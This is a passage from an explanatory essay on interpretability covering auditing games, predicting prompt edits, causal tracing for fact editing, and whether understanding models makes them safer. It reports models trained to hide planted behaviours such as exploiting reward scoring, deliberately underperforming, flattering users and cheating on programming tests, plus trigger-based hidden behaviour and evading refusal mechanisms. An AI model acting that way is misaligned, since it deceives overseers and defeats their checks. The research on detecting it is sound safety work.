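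The same weights helped the researchers and hindered the participants, so the effect of seeing inside a model depends on who is looking. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that opening up a model makes nobody accountable unless it has a critical audience, meaning people with the time, expertise and desire to question it. They draw on two and a half years of research into how governments and analysts use models.

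The developers of the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions, let anyone examine its details. They noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and they felt that openness made people less inclined to dispute the results, though they did not measure this effect. People may take openness as a sign that somebody else has checked the model.

Experts can also fail to be critical. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British model of pensions. It was well qualified to do so because it uses the same kind of model, but Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to question whether that kind of model was the right one. Even a developer of Pensim2 understood only parts of it. The developer could follow how its spreadsheets applied each parameter, but had "no idea how those parameters were developed". Colleagues might have been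 able to explain them, but nobody can explain the parameters of a trained neural network, because nobody chose them.

Kemper and Kolkman also discuss glitches, small malfunctions that may make people notice a tool they had taken for granted. They caution that a glitch has this effect only if people take it to mean something, and most people dismiss it as a fault in their device. In the apartment experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by warning people about what was odd and asking them to take it into account.

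### Searching for a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other people, who know there is something to find, serve as a critical audience and look for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two games from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how people score its answers, and three of four teams discovered the objective. The teams had different kinds of access, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from those of skill and luck. In the other, Taylor and colleagues found that access to models' answers alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

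People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. It investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers had trained these models not to disclose their planted behaviours. The auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

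The auditor could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. With nothing else, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best additional tools do not read activations at all:

| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| The model continues raw text, outside the format of a chat | 58.0% |
| The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| The model completes a reply whose first words someone else has written | 51.6% |

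Tools that used the model's internals helped with some models. When the researchers had planted a behaviour by training a model on documents describing it, and had used the weaker of two kinds of training to stop it confessing, five such tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they had used the stronger kind, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than without them. One tool altered activations to make models more honest, and success with it fell to 22.3% overall. Models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

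The experiment compared finished tools, so it does not show that answers contain more information than activations. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and the auditor could give that model hints. Without this help, they did no better than ordinary conversation. Most of the tools that read activations used the same 50 general prompts every time, and such a tool might have done better with better-chosen prompts.

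In one case, reading activations helped the auditor discover that some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with a reader trained to answer questions about activations. However, it succeeded in 15 when it used raw text, so looking inside the models was helpful but not necessary.

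### Predicting what a change will do

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect from the inside. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested similar tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, the language model Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short program with this function:

function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }

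Gemma gave the range of values returned by randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused the mistake.

The researchers collected many such cases and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Opus always saw the original conversation. In some tests it could also make up to five requests to a sparse autoencoder, a trained reader or a natural language autoencoder. None of these improved its predictions. The result was the same when other leading models made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool.

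Opus used the tools, and they sometimes supplied useful evidence, such as an association that the model had memorised. But they misled Opus or left out the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit. Their output almost always mentioned both the thing to be edited and the behaviour, without connecting them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

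Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why such tools do better in auditing games. If a model is hiding the word "moon", the concept may appear in its activations even though nobody has mentioned it, which is a strong clue. But the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so Opus could read them there. It needed evidence of whether the names had caused the mistake.

The test covered only tools that read activations. The researchers did not let Opus change activations or prompts, because it could then have come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Tools that trace circuits might reveal causes that activation-reading tools miss.

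Anyone who has the model can also try the edit directly, so people need such tools most when no simple edit would settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for these harder cases. But the tools might do better there than they did with Gemma's mistake, because a suspicion that the model never writes down is missing from the conversation, as a planted secret is.

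### Where to correct a fact

People may also want to look inside a model to correct it. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". To find where this fact is, researchers often use causal tracing. They record the model's activations on the sentence, run the model again with noise added to the input so that it no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the original activations in one place at a time. The place where restoring them does most to bring back "Paris" is supposed to be where the model stores the fact. An editing method called ROME then changes the weights there.

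According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that the layer where edits work best is largely unrelated to the layer that tracing picks out. Researchers had often treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place, without checking whether editing elsewhere would have worked as well or better.

An edit can change a model's output as intended without changing the part responsible for the original output. In the network of nine numbers, the output is off when both inputs are on because h2 cancels h1. Someone who wants the output to be on in that case could remove h2's connection to the output unit. They could also leave h2 alone and double the weight on h1, so that the output unit receives 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and switches on. Neither edit changes the output in the other three rows. The second edit therefore works as well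 as the first, even though h1 was not what had kept the output off.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case in a language model where the best possible edit at a chosen location succeeds, although the behaviour is clearly not localised there. Tracing can also give inconsistent results for a single fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20 for three different openings of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

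Later studies have found that the usefulness of tracing depends on the model and the editing method:

- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in gaps. The correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other.
- In *Behemoth* (2026), tracing pointed to the best layers for ROME. For fine-tuning, which is ordinary further training, it overlooked the last layers, where edits did least damage to the model's other answers.
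- In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), tracing pointed to early layers in two Llama models, but editing those layers seriously damaged the models' general abilities. The researchers edited middle layers instead.
- *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined tracing with other tests to remove what a model knew about particular people. The layers found in this way were important for removing that knowledge selectively.

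So tracing may correctly identify where a model recalls a fact without showing where to change it. Someone editing the model also needs to know what else depends on that part. Other knowledge of a model's internals has been more useful for editing. ROME and similar early methods considerably damaged models' general abilities. Barez and colleagues report that newer methods have largely reduced this damage by using discoveries about how activations represent knowledge.

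### What failure and success show

Looking inside may not help because people lack access to the right things, because their tool does not show what they need, or because they do not use what it shows. The researchers studying the chip could record and change everything, so lack of access cannot be the reason in that case. Access was also complete in the apartment experiments, and a short warning removed the difference, so the problem was the users' attention.

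Karvonen and colleagues' result is harder to explain. Better prompts and different predictors made no difference, which suggests that the users were not at fault. The activations may contain the causes of the model's behaviour without the tools showing them, in which case people need better tools. Or activations alone may not be enough, and people may also need to study the weights or circuits.

Sheshadri and colleagues found clear cases of the auditor failing to use its tools well. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. It also never used the simple version of the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the attempts where that version was available. The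 auditor was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

Success can be misleading too, because people can often succeed without understanding how the system works. In the apartment experiments, participants could have improved their estimates by copying the model without looking at its weights. Karvonen and colleagues also trained language models on the results of their editing experiments. These models became much better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, including on prompts from a source not in the training data. But another model trained on the same results predicted these effects just as well. Both models had learned something about behaviour from the training, and there was no sign that either drew on its own internal workings.

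A tool can also get credit for a discovery that people could have made without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described four cases in which natural language autoencoders helped explain a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated some of the prompts in its training data into English but left the responses in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have helped researchers choose among several guesses, but the cases do not show that they needed it.

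Success is better evidence of understanding when it extends to cases that a shortcut would not cover. In the apartment experiment, the designers predicted how the model would fail on apartments they had invented, and they could say which number to change to reduce the error. They could not have done either by knowing only that the model was usually accurate.

### Whether understanding makes models safer

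Barez and colleagues say it is "largely untested" whether understanding how models work makes them safer, though many researchers have assumed that it does. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is "not a panacea" and that developers should combine it with tests of behaviour and other safeguards.

Looking inside a model can reveal problems that standard tests of behaviour miss. For example, researchers have trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues detected this hidden behaviour from the models' activations. But better training may make such failures rarer, and Barez and colleagues report no agreement on whether people will still need to look inside models in the long run.

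Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving its users. They search 30% of the model's computations and would certainly recognise the mechanism if they came across it. If it exists, it is equally likely to be anywhere in those computations, searched or not. When they find nothing, the probability that it exists falls only to about 41%. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state how much of a model they examined and with which tools, instead of announcing that it has no such mechanism.

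An explanation can also pass careful tests and still be incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of how small networks learn a family of mathematical operations. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader one. Researchers who had designed a safeguard around the first account might have had to revise the safeguard twice.

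People can use a correct account of how a model works for different purposes. Someone who knows how a model refuses dangerous requests could strengthen that mechanism or write a request that does not activate it.
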